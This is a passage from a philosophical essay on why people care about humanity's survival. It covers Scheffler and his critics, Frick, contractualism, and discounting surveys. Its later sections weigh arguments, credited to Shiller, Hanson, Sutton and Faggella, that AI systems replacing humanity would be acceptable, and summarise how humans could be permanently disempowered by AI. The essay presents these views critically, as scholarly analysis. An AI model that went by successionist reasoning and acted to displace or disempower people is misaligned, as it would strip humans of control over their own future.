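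The claim about preservation doesn't hold for everything we value. People enjoy a firework display without wanting it to go on all night, and a novel can be better for ending where it does. Scheffler's argument works only if humanity is more like the choir than the novel. For most people it probably is, because they don't think of human history as a story approaching its proper ending.

### Greaves's objections

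Hilary Greaves, who wrote *The case for strong longtermism* with MacAskill, criticised Scheffler's book in a review. She agrees that we have strong reasons to worry about future generations. But she thinks Scheffler exaggerates how far his reasons differ from a broadly utilitarian account, on which everyone's welfare matters equally and extinction would be terrible because it would prevent so much welfare.

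One of her objections is that Scheffler describes our concern without justifying it. If someone asks why we should worry about future generations, he answers that we love humanity and would be distressed to lose it. They can then ask why we should love humanity, which is nearly the same question.

Greaves is harsher about reasons of interest. If these are reasons of self-interest, she thinks that paying them much attention would be "somewhat grotesque", because someone would be worrying that his own life might feel less worthwhile when quadrillions of people might never get to live. Scheffler denies that he means self-interest. He says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the interest then adds no further reason. If future people matter to us because we love humanity, the real reason is that love. If they matter whether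 or not we love humanity, the reason is the one the utilitarian account already gives.

Greaves also thinks Scheffler is unfair to utilitarians when he suggests that they can appeal only to duty and sympathy. They can say that the world will be much better if later generations flourish, and that this gives us a reason to help, without claiming that we have a duty to help. A utilitarian can also be moved by love. In her view, future generations matter, and because we recognise this and are "somewhat decent creatures", they also matter to us.

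Scheffler can answer the objection about justification. If someone asks a woman why she is sitting up all night with a sick boy, "He's my son" is a complete answer. She doesn't have to add that his recovery would make the world better. Common-sense morality includes many agent-relative reasons of this kind. But people also love violent gangs and worthless causes, so an attachment can justify concern only if its object deserves it. Meijers and Wolters doubt that anyone could explain why we are right to value humanity without appealing to some moral commitment.

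The charge of self-absorption is also too strong. A mother may say that her life would be ruined if her daughter died, and this is grotesque only if it is her reason for calling an ambulance. Still, her interest in her daughter's survival comes from her love, and Greaves is right that Scheffler's reasons of interest also come largely from love. Scheffler admits that the four reasons may not be fully separate, and Meijers and Wolters suspect that love is the basic one.

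Greaves's own explanation has a weakness. If we came to care about humanity by recognising how much welfare the future could contain, then the larger that future might be, the more we should care about humanity's survival. The couple who would settle for three centuries don't seem to think this way. So attachment and the utilitarian account can support different choices, even though both imply that extinction would be terrible.

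Meijers and Wolters also question how much these reasons weigh. People in rich countries surely have non-moral reasons for wanting to end global poverty, but those reasons are trivial compared with the badness of poverty itself. This comparison is less damaging in the case of extinction, because poverty has victims whose claims nobody can reasonably dispute, while philosophers disagree about whether it is bad at all that possible people never live. Meijers and Wolters themselves count it as a virtue that Scheffler's reasons don't depend on resolving that dispute.

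### Loving humanity without loving future individuals

"Humanity" could mean a biological species, a civilisation or a large number of people. In a 2020 paper in Inquiry, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that the humanity we love is more than a biological species, because it has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. Someone who loves humanity in this sense will care about future generations because they carry on that history. But this love doesn't give us reasons to be directly concerned about the fate of individual future people.

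Someone can be attached to humanity and want it to continue without loving the particular people who will live in the future. Many attachments work this way. A supporter who has followed a football club for fifty years wants it to have players in 2080, but she doesn't love those players and would be just as happy with a different eleven.

Love for humanity could conflict with concern for individuals. Wallace mentions Nietzsche's worry that social conditions that met most people's basic needs might be bad for genuine cultural achievement. Someone who loved only humanity's achievements might then regret a future in which nearly everyone was comfortable.

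Handfield's *A good exit* describes a conflict in the opposite direction. In the very distant future, when the Sun has made the Earth too hot and no better refuge is left, any further generations will have wretched lives. The people alive then may still want successors to carry on what they have built, although it would be impartially better to have none. Here attachment would favour creating people whose lives were not worth living. Most of us would surely object, so concern for individuals must limit what we do out of love for humanity.

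*On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim that we love humanity. It argues that our reactions to a series of possible futures reveal a direct concern for humanity's survival and flourishing, and therefore for future generations. This is compatible with much of Wallace's view, because a person can care directly about humanity, as the football supporter does about her club, without caring directly about each future person.

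### Frick on humanity's final value

Some people may feel no attachment to humanity. The philosopher Johann Frick offers a reason to want humanity to continue that would apply to them too. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he compares two possible reasons to ensure its long-term survival. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value.

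Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, in something like the way natural wonders and great works of art are. He points to our capacity for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history. A person who felt nothing when a great cathedral burned down would be missing something about its value, and on Frick's view the same is true of someone indifferent to human extinction.

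Suppose trillions of people all lived at once and humanity then died out. If only the number of happy lives mattered, this would be as good as the same lives spread over a million years. Frick thinks we have reason to make humanity last longer, but no reason to make it more numerous at a given time. People can cherish, protect or savour a valuable thing without wanting more examples of it.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds an ambiguity in Frick's argument. She reasons that he must be talking about individual humans, since there is only one humanity and we can't have more examples of it. But if we can respect the value of humans without wanting more of them, we can respect it and still let humanity die out by having no children. Frick told her he did not intend this conclusion.

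Her own comparison suggests a solution. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building a second one, because the stone lasts. But every tree in a forest will die, so someone who wants to keep the forest must go on planting trees, though they don't have to want a bigger forest. In the same way, preserving humanity requires some new people in each generation, though Finneron-Burns notes that it is unclear how many. One surviving couple who could barely feed themselves would keep the species alive, but she thinks few people who worry about extinction would find this reassuring.

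Frick also thinks we have reason to want humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", not merely to "grimly soldier on". On this view, permanent disempowerment could destroy much of humanity's value while leaving billions of people alive. If machines made every important decision, people might still write songs and raise children, but they could no longer act on their moral reasoning about where their societies should go.

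### Extinction as a wrong to people already alive

Finneron-Burns had approached extinction differently in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), applying contractualism, a theory associated with the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if every principle that allows it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People must object from their own standpoint, for example because of what the principle would do to their body, plans or relationships, and not merely because the world would contain less value.

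She considered four possible objections to causing extinction. It would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and the only intelligent life we know of, bring pain and early death to people now alive, and cause them psychological harm, such as grief or the feeling that their lives were pointless. She accepted the last two as grounds for rejecting a principle that permits causing extinction. In her view, a possible person who never exists has no standpoint from which to object, and the loss of civilisation matters only through its effects on somebody.

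On Finneron-Burns's account, nobody would be wronged if everyone freely and cheerfully decided not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably. But if a laboratory secretly released a virus that made everyone infertile, its staff would wrong everyone who wanted children and everyone who suffered from the loss of a human future.

This makes attachment morally important in a way that Scheffler's book doesn't emphasise. The choirmaster's grief harms him, and he can object to being made to suffer it. Meijers and Wolters similarly suggest that if justice requires us to protect people's capacity to live what they regard as good lives, and if this depends on there being later generations, then we may owe it to our contemporaries to see that later generations exist and flourish. Fulfilling this duty would also benefit people not yet born.

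Contractualism of this kind stays close to a present-person view. If AI killed everyone without warning, the wrong would mainly be the killing of eight billion people, which is more than enough to condemn it. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object that both Finneron-Burns and Frick assume that never existing can't harm anyone. Without that assumption, the people who would never live might have claims of their own, though most people find it hard to see who would be making them.

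### Whether later generations already benefit us

The unborn have no say in Finneron-Burns's account, and theories that base justice on mutual benefit seem to leave them out too, because we can help or harm people who will be born in 2150 but they can apparently do nothing for us. Philosophers call this the non-reciprocity problem. Corvino (2022) replies in *Why we need future generations* that the unborn already benefit us.

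Corvino gives the example of the Channel Tunnel, which more than 15,000 workers helped build between 1988 and 1994. It cost £9.5 billion, four-fifths of it borrowed, and the company that owns it paid its first dividend only in 2009. Investors put up the money because they expected decades of passengers, many of them not yet born. He concludes that, in a sense, those passengers helped pay the workers' wages in advance. Much company research and government borrowing depends on future people in a similar way.

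He thinks even people whose lives will never overlap with ours can help us. Suppose astronomers discover that the Sun will explode in 2100. A woman thinking of buying a long-term bond in 2040 knows that, by 2070, hardly anyone will lend to a society with thirty years left. People who can no longer borrow may see little point in repaying old debts, so her bond could become worthless. She might spend the money instead. In the real world, the expectation that people will be born after 2100 helps protect savings like hers.

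Corvino thinks these economic benefits give us a better reason to need future generations than Scheffler's claims about value do. He imagines aliens who secretly spread an infertility virus and tell only one person, a cancer researcher. Her work has lost its long-term purpose, but she still has her salary, her colleagues' respect and the pleasure of solving hard problems. Corvino doubts she has a decisive reason to stop. If the news became public, her funders would withdraw and her colleagues would think the work pointless, and then she would give up. He may be right about what would keep her at work, but she could stay for the salary and still feel she had lost what mattered most about the job.

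The economic benefits are real, but they probably don't amount to reciprocity. When two neighbours look after each other's children, each does something for the other and either could stop. Future passengers did nothing for the tunnel workers in 1990. The workers benefited from the investors' belief that there would be passengers, and would have earned the same wages if that belief had been false. Corvino admits that the unborn also can't refuse what we offer them.

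A young investor in 1990 might receive money in 2030 from a passenger born in 2000. That is a real exchange, but it is between people whose lives overlap. We are connected to people born after we die only by a chain of such exchanges, each between one generation and the next.

Corvino can reply that if we left later people too poor to continue what we started, investors would foresee this and we would lose out. This gives us a selfish reason to leave them enough, like a farmer's reason to look after his soil. But by Corvino's own reasoning, we would owe them only the minimum that keeps our investments sound, and only while it costs us less than we gain.

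Scheffler's version doesn't rely on money, but it faces the same difficulty. Our confidence in our projects depends on expecting successors, but those successors do nothing to give us that confidence. He claims only that people who care about reciprocity will also respond to this kind of mutual dependence. Perhaps many will, although gratitude that we can hope for successors seems a more natural response than feeling that we owe them something in return.

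### A thousand years or a million

The views discussed here differ over how much a longer or larger future is worth. The table compares them, assuming that the people in every future flourish.

| View | More people alive at once | A longer future |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | Better in proportion | Better in proportion |
| Scheffler's reasons of interest | Little difference once there are enough people to continue our projects | Levels off once those projects have had time to bear fruit |
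| Love and valuation | Little difference above a minimum | Levels off, though perhaps slowly |
| Frick's final value | No difference above a minimum | Better, but not clearly in proportion |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | No difference | No difference once the end is too distant to upset anyone alive now |
| Corvino's economic benefits | Some difference, through larger markets | Levels off within a century or so |

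The last row levels off fastest because investors care less about distant returns. At a discount rate of 5% a year, payments after the first century make up less than 1% of an endless investment's present value.

Love and valuation are harder to judge. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years. If humanity lasts another thousand years, there will be 125 billion more lives, and if it lasts a million, 125 trillion. For someone who simply adds up well-being, going from a thousand years to a million is worth 999 times as much as going from immediate extinction to a thousand years.

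Suppose a woman is attached to humanity, and 200 more years would give her half of what she wants from its survival. Every further 200 years would give her half of what is still missing. A thousand years would then give her 97% of what she wants, and the following 999,000 years would provide the other 3%. For her, the difference between immediate extinction and a thousand years matters about 31 times as much as the difference between a thousand years and a million.

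These two people would choose differently under risk. Suppose they could choose between humanity surviving for a thousand years for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of a million years and a 99% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble gives 10,000 years on average, so the person who adds up well-being takes it. The woman would refuse it unless the chance of a million years were at least 97%, and she may refuse because she cares passionately about avoiding extinction.

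The rate at which her concern levels off is an assumption. Scheffler says that we have reasons to want the chain of generations to extend into the indefinite future. This need not mean that he wants as long a future as possible, because a wish without an end date need not become stronger as the future gets longer. The woman would be sorry to learn that humanity had only a thousand years left, and devastated to learn that it had ten. She also doesn't want people in the year 3026 to give up. They will have their own attachments and will want humanity to continue, just as she does now.

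Handfield's model shows how each generation can have a strong reason to continue without any of them needing an enormous future. He divides a generation's well-being into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here wᵢ is the well-being of generation i, pᵢ is its private goods, sᵢ is its shared goods, and n is the number of generations in the whole of human history. Handfield also assumes that our projects need only a limited time after our deaths, so extra generations eventually add little to our own shared goods. Every possible history has a last few generations, and they suffer most from extinction, whenever it comes. Delaying extinction would still benefit the people alive when it would otherwise have come, and the new final generation could not complain that the delay had made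 it worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed.

On Frick's view, how much more a longer future matters depends on whether final value adds up over time. If humanity produces a certain amount of final value each year, a million years contain a thousand times as much as a thousand years do, however many people are alive. But final value may just give us a reason to protect what has it, with no total to maximise. People who love a cathedral would be horrified to see it demolished tomorrow, but few would think it a thousand times better for it to stand for a million years than for a thousand.

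Handfield tests whether a long history is valuable in itself by imagining two versions of humanity. In one, a population the size of New York's dies out fairly soon. In the other, a population the size of a small English city survives much longer. Both versions contain the same number of lives, and each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. Frick presumably would prefer it, since he thinks we have reason to prolong humanity but not to make it larger. Some readers will share that preference, but it seems much weaker than the wish to avoid extinction now.

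The difference in scale matters most when risks are tiny. Greaves offers 10¹⁶ as a fairly conservative estimate of the number of future people. She calculates that, on this estimate, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001% is roughly as bad as killing a tenth of the population over the next century, or about a billion people. Attachment alone could support this comparison only if we minded the loss of humanity's future as much as ten million billion deaths, and even someone who loved humanity deeply would be unlikely to care that much.

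## Which successors would satisfy the wish for continuation

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler says that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". In this chain, which has led to us, each generation produces the next "in the familiar way". He doesn't mean that any particular family line should continue, even our own, and he rejects as "reductionist" the idea that our successors are only our biological descendants.

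Lawrence Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, quotes these remarks and doubts that the causal links have to be so familiar. His thought experiments separate belonging to our species from inheriting our culture, which normally go together. Suppose scientists cloned people from Egyptian mummies. The clones would skip a hundred generations, but Crocker sees no reason to love them less as fellow humans. Then suppose aliens kidnapped everyone in Calgary and raised their descendants without any knowledge of Earth. We might wish those descendants well and want to send them parcels, but they wouldn't continue anything we are doing. Of Scheffler's four reasons, only love might still apply.

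Crocker then returns to the infertile world. The youngest humans are in their seventies when a spaceship crashes on Earth. Its passengers can never go home, so they immerse themselves in human culture. They argue with the last humans about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one of them helps a man with his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the last humans might still regret the end of their species, but less than if their culture were dying with them.

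These aliens are causally connected to us, since they learn from the last humans and their books. If beings in another galaxy who had never heard of us happened to write a play identical to *Hamlet*, we would be astonished but not much comforted. So Crocker has shown that the causal connection can run through teaching as well as birth, but not that it is unnecessary. The regret that remains in his example also suggests that people want more than the survival of their culture. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whom Scheffler quotes with approval, wanted animals descended from his own species to continue to exist, and called this a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference". Crocker's aliens would not satisfy that preference, though descendants who had evolved into a new species would.

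Crocker also asks whether artificial intelligence could take the aliens' place. He thinks the answer depends almost entirely on whether artificial consciousness is possible.

### The case for artificial successors

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds with every morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, and without human failings such as cruelty and ageing. He then argues from a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves by greatly harming future generations, even if our choice changes who will exist. In that case, harming the future can only mean choosing lower well-being over higher. Shiller sees no good reason to forbid that yet allow us to pass up a much better future that would require little sacrifice from us. The land, energy and materials that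 sustain human beings could sustain artificial creatures with better lives, so he concludes that we should let them replace us.

He doesn't propose to force anyone or shorten anyone's life. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their "artificial progeny" for company. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do this, and calls it only the "good and decent" course.

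Shiller's principle applies only if the cost to ourselves is comparatively low. If people would be as dismayed by the end of humanity as Scheffler believes, the cost is not low, however pleasant the company. Shiller would answer that this attachment is a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But an employer who favours his own race wrongs the applicants he turns away, whereas a couple who have a daughter instead of building a machine turn nobody away. (Once such machines existed, they might of course have claims of their own.)

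In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher reaches a milder conclusion from Scheffler's own premises. He thinks later beings help to give our lives meaning because they think and value things roughly as we do and carry on similar projects. He rejects the explanation that they are our own children, because the infertile world would dismay people who never wanted any, and he finds it implausible that belonging to the human species is what matters. Robots could carry on our projects, and they might do it better, because they could work tirelessly, resist disease and survive long journeys through space. He would be content for human and artificial offspring to exist side by side.

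To test this, Danaher repeats Scheffler's doomsday scenario with a next generation made up entirely of such robots. He thinks the prospect of their destruction would cause similar despair, and that this shows we can be equally invested in artificial successors. But his scenario includes no human successors. Hiller's traveller, who has lost her apples, will be desperate to keep her oranges even if she would much rather have had the apples. So Danaher's test may show that artificial successors would be far better than none, but not that they would be as good as human ones.

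All of these arguments have conditions. Danaher wants his robots' abilities to be within or only slightly beyond the human range, because beings very different from us might not care about our projects. He would accept their behaviour as evidence of consciousness, as we do with other people. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks for successors that are conscious, that are distinct individuals instead of a hive mind, and that have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. It notes that even a machine that wanted only paperclips would study physics to make more of them. It is less clear that such a machine would be interested in music.

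### Whether AI systems would be our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI systems will literally be our descendants, a case he first made in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). A critical blog post, *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), quotes his warning that people whose instinct is to fight their descendants for being strange are making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

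In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson draws on the general theory of natural selection to define a thing's descendants as the later, similar things that it causes to exist. Descendants can arise through culture as well as genes, so a novelist's descendants include the novels her book inspires. AI systems are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can, and Hanson concludes that they deserve the indulgence parents show to children who turn out differently from themselves.

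Commenters on the post replied that people care about particular people and about humanity because of what human beings share. People don't care about descendants merely because they are descendants, so calling machines "descendants" doesn't make anyone care about them. The appeal to evolution doesn't make them care either. A couple who decide to have no children may be making an evolutionary mistake in Hanson's sense, but that gives them no reason to change their minds.

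Hanson's own standards also exclude the AI systems people fear most. He says the descendants most worth indulging include those who do the least harm to our other descendants. Machines that killed our children would fail that test, even if they carried on our music.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, thinks some kind of succession is inevitable, whether by AI systems or by AI-enhanced people. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasons that no single authority controls the world, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He says we can choose to regard AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified.

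Patel accepted all four steps but took no comfort from them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them, so kinship isn't enough to make a successor acceptable. He suggested that we treat AI as good parents treat their children, by teaching it sound values without planning its whole life. When Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents can give their children a good education without them. Sutton added that no change should be imposed on people.

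Hanson himself recognises that parents' indulgence has limits. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he imagines a family that has run a grocery for ten generations. A father who disowned his son for preferring software would seem petty, but nearly every parent could imagine a crime that would make them disown a child. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future society of robots, and he says that many readers refuse to accept the robots as their descendants and that some would prefer everything to end.

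### Value from a cosmic point of view

Some supporters of succession don't rely on kinship. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium that the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked, shouldn't we let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further and have experiences better than any of ours? A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because developers train AI on human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

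The researcher's point is weak if it concerns only the text. A library preserves human writing, but few people would say that humanity had survived in a library that nobody could read. Faggella's argument is harder to dismiss. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". But if the machines were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them. Her reply is stronger as an appeal to an agent-relative reason. Human beings may then favour humanity as a mother favours her son, without claiming that humanity is more valuable from an impartial point of view.

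Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious beings have an important place in the universe. These beliefs are compatible, since someone can think that consciousness matters enormously but that it doesn't matter who has it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk, by making replacement look desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well explain their appeal, but it doesn't show that they are false.

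Even if Faggella were right about value, someone would have to decide whether to act on his view. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligent AI without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He is writing about a risk to human survival, and the case for asking first seems even stronger when the purpose of the plan is to end humanity.

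### Extinction, replacement and disempowerment compared

The table shows how far three outcomes would satisfy each kind of concern. For simplicity, nobody alive today dies early in any of them. Human births stop under both extinction and replacement, but under replacement, conscious AI systems with good lives take humanity's place.

| Concern | Extinction with no successor | Replacement by AI systems | Permanent disempowerment |
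|---|---|---|---|
| Love of one's own descendants | Unmet | Unmet, unless families come to love artificial children | Met if descendants live well |
| Contribution to art and science | Unmet | Met if the AI systems care about the work | Met in part |
| Contribution to medicine | Unmet once the last patients die | Unmet once the last patients die | Met |
| Contribution to self-government | Unmet | Doubtful | Unmet |
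| Attachment to humanity | Unmet | Met in part at best | Met in part |

A couple who hope for grandchildren would be little better off if artificial successors replaced humanity than if humanity left no successors. Adoptive parents love children who don't share their genes, so the couple's daughter might come to love an artificial child she had raised. But the artificial offspring Danaher describes could begin life as adults and might never need a parent. Shared values might make them good colleagues, but no family would have raised them.

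For people who care about their work, which successors would satisfy them depends on what the work is for. A mathematician might be delighted to think of AI systems building on her theorems for a million years. A cancer researcher would find less comfort in successors who couldn't get cancer. Danaher counts such robustness as an advantage, but it would mean there were no patients for the researcher to help, whereas a disempowered humanity would still have them.

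Work on politics shows most clearly why the survival of families is not enough. Robert Wilbin's summary of an August 2025 interview describes how people could lose control even if every AI followed its instructions. Once AI can do everything people do, and more cheaply, citizens become a cost to the state instead of an asset. They can only campaign for a larger share of what the machines produce, and governments that restrict this campaigning may gain an advantage over those that don't. Meanwhile, communication between machines shapes more and more of the culture. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* adds that some versions of this process violate nobody's property rights. A family could therefore keep its house and savings for centuries while losing any say in the laws it lives under.

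A woman who has spent her life helping to write a constitution would not be content if later citizens were permanently disempowered. She wants them to argue about the document and amend it, and without power they could do neither effectively. Most individuals already have little influence over their governments, as Sutton remarks, but citizens acting together have won the vote and ended wars, and their children can still hope to do such things.

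Attachment to humanity is the hardest concern to satisfy in part. If a football club closed and a rugby club took over its ground, colours and songs, an old supporter might be glad that something had survived and still feel that she had lost her club. Replacement by AI systems could be like that. But the supporter might not be much happier if her club survived only to play exhibition matches for tourists. Shiller suggests that, if our species is worth preserving for the sake of diversity, "a token number" of humans in small communities would be enough. That might keep the species going, but it is far from the flourishing that Frick thinks we have reason to want.

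How bad disempowerment would be also depends on how well people would live under it. If the survivors' lives were so bad that they would have been better off never existing, someone with only conditional concern would prefer extinction, and so might a loving grandmother. If their lives were comfortable, the grandmother would probably prefer disempowerment to any number of happy machines.

A longtermist who simply adds up well-being could rank the outcomes very differently. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of future lives includes conscious machines, so replacement could preserve most of the value they have in mind. If Shiller's assumptions hold, replacement could even be better than human survival. For this longtermist, the case for preventing replacement depends on how likely the machines are to be conscious and to live well, while the couple hoping for grandchildren would want to prevent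 it regardless.

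## What surveys and experiments show about concern for later generations

The couple hoping for grandchildren are imaginary, and Scheffler and his critics mostly guess how people would react to the end of humanity. Economists and psychologists have asked thousands of real people about later generations. Most of their questions are about how well future people will live, rather than whether there will be any.

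### Lives saved now and lives saved later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. In one version, people had to suppose that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now, and that the government could afford only one of two programmes. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and Programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. A second question changed the number of lives Programme B would save, so that different people faced different trade-offs. Cropper and her colleagues used the answers to estimate how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today.

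| Years until the later lives are saved | Later lives equal to one today | Yearly discount rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% | 475 |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% | 480 |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% | 462 |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% | 528 |
| 100 | 45 | 3.8% | 442 |

These rates are much higher than the 1.5% that Nordhaus used, at which between four and five lives in a century would equal one today. But the rate falls as the delay grows. The number of future lives that equal one today grows 11-fold over the first 50 years, but only about fourfold over the next 50. One curve that Cropper and colleagues fitted to their data gives a life T years away a weight of about T^(−0.8). If we extend that curve to 800,000 years, far beyond anything they asked about, all later generations together count a little over twice as much as the present one. A constant rate of 1.5% gives a similar total of 1.8.

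Answers also varied widely around the median. 47% of people preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 a century later. About 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

The reasons people gave for their choices make the figures harder to interpret. In a poll of the Washington area, 31% of those who always chose the present said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. These answers are predictions, and someone who expects doctors to cure pollution-related cancers by 2090 can value a life in that year as highly as a life today and still choose to save people now. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like a real preference for the present.

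For delays of 25 years or more, respondents with children under 18 at home had a discount rate about 1.5 percentage points higher than others, meaning they gave less weight to the distant future. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. This explanation fits parents' love for their living children well, but the finding does not support the idea that parenthood makes people care more about remote generations.

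### Changing the question

In 2003 the decision researcher Shane Frederick put several versions of the life-saving question to 401 people. The versions differed, among other things, in whether they asked people to choose or to supply a number. People's apparent preferences varied widely with the version, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation.

| | Choice | Matching |
|---|---|---|
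| What people read | Programme A will save 100 lives now. Programme B will save 200 lives 25 years from now. | Programme A will save 100 lives now. Programme B will save ___ lives 25 years from now. |
| What they have to do | Choose a programme | Fill in the number that makes the two programmes equally good |

The left-hand column shortens the wording of Cropper and colleagues, and the right-hand column adapts it to illustrate the other method. Frederick found less discounting with matching than with choice. One possible explanation is that people making a choice are drawn to the earlier benefit and think about the delay, whereas people filling in a number focus on balancing the numbers. For anyone who values lives equally regardless of when they are saved, the obvious answer is 100.

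It isn't clear that either method reveals what people really think. The choice question is closer to practice, since governments have to choose between programmes, and people may just fill in the blank space with an easy answer. But if a change of wording can make the preference for the present disappear, we can't treat 45 to 1 as a stable measure of how much Americans value lives a century away.

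The psychologist Kyle Fiore Law and his colleagues ran six studies to try to separate uncertainty from distance in time (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 5,095 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. In the first study, 246 people chose repeatedly between saving one person now for certain and a chance of saving ten people between 100 and 100,000 years from now. That chance ranged from 0% to 100%.

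Someone who counts all lives equally should choose the ten whenever the chance of saving them is above 10%, so a person who switches only at 75% is treating a later life as worth about 0.13 of a present one. Participants chose the ten more often as the chance rose, but they demanded a higher chance the further in the future the ten people lived. Doubt about the future therefore explains some of the preference for the present, but the preference remains even when the odds are stated. Participants may also have doubted the stated odds, since it is hard to believe that anything we do today has exactly an 80% chance of saving ten people 100,000 years from now.

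### How many generations count

Other surveys measure how far ahead concern extends. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, report five studies with 3,876 Americans. They asked about 600 people how many future generations society should consider when making collective decisions, and defined a generation as everyone born in a 25-year period. The average answer was about 11 generations, or 275 years. A separate group, asked about government decisions, gave an average of about nine. However, the question first described the obligation to protect the world for future generations as "a universal value that most people share", which may have discouraged people from answering zero.

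Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked 499 Americans nearly the same question without that introduction. The average went up instead of down, to 17 generations. They also asked people to place the present generation and each of the next 50 in circles of moral concern similar to Broad's. On average, concern reached zero about 28 generations, or 700 years, from now.

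Few people may have given an answer near that average. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread, was 21 generations, and the highest possible on a scale from 0 to 50 with an average of 28 is about 25. Many people must therefore have answered near one end or the other, showing concern for only the first few generations or for nearly all 50. The scale also stopped at 50 generations, so someone whose concern lasts 1,250 years would give the same answer as someone whose concern never ends.

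The 2025 research takes its title from a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, that decisions should take account of the seventh generation to come. In its final study, participants rated their moral concern for each of 50 later generations from 0 (none) to 3 (the most). Among people whose concern declined with distance, the average rating fell below 1 at the eighth generation, to 0.92. Law and colleagues see this as largely in line with the Haudenosaunee principle. But these participants still had some concern for the eighth generation, and the number seven depends on using 1 as the cutoff.

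About half the participants in that study first imagined picking up glass from a bottle they had dropped on a hiking trail, much as in MacAskill's example. They then read and reflected on arguments that future people matter whenever they live. Their concern for later generations was about a third of a standard deviation higher than other participants'. Perhaps the arguments persuaded them, or perhaps people who have just read that future people matter are more inclined to say so.

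Limiting the amount of concern people can give makes a bigger difference. In a supplementary study, participants divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and the next 100, and gave more than half to the present one. If we read the points as weights, all later generations together count for less than the present generation. Even a moderate view on which weight halves with each generation gives the future a total equal to the present. Including people seven centuries away in a moral circle is much easier when it takes nothing from the living than when it means giving them something that living people could have had.

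### Equal concern for every generation

A minority of people report concern for future generations that hardly fades with distance in time. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in eight studies with 6,866 Americans. Participants rated seven statements with people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now in mind. One statement was that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In the four main samples that used the finished test, between 17% and 23% of people scored highly at every distance, a pattern the researchers call "impartial intergenerational beneficence".

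In one study, 791 participants divided 100 points of moral concern among their family and friends, strangers, nature and future people. The impartial group gave 61 points to people close to them and 8 to future generations, while everyone else gave 70 and 4. The impartial group are not neutralists in Broad's sense, because they still favored their own circle by a wide margin. They fit his description of ordinary morality, with a little more concern for later generations.

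*Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026) reports 15 studies in which respondents consistently showed less moral concern for future generations than for present-day groups, even marginalised ones.

People's answers can look much more impartial when they rate one period without comparing it with others. In an early version of the test, people who were first asked about 100 years ahead rated their concern for that period at 6.10 out of 7, and later rated their concern for 10,000 years ahead at 5.52. Those who were first asked about 10,000 years ahead rated their concern for it at 6.05, almost the same as the first group's rating for 100 years. Syropoulos and colleagues dealt with this by showing all the periods together, which makes the decline easier to see but also prompts people to think that distance ought to matter.

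### The wish to leave a legacy

Concern for later generations may come partly from a wish to be remembered by them. Syropoulos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between the two in a sample of 542 people. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) note that people who agree with longtermist ideas tend to care more about their legacy.

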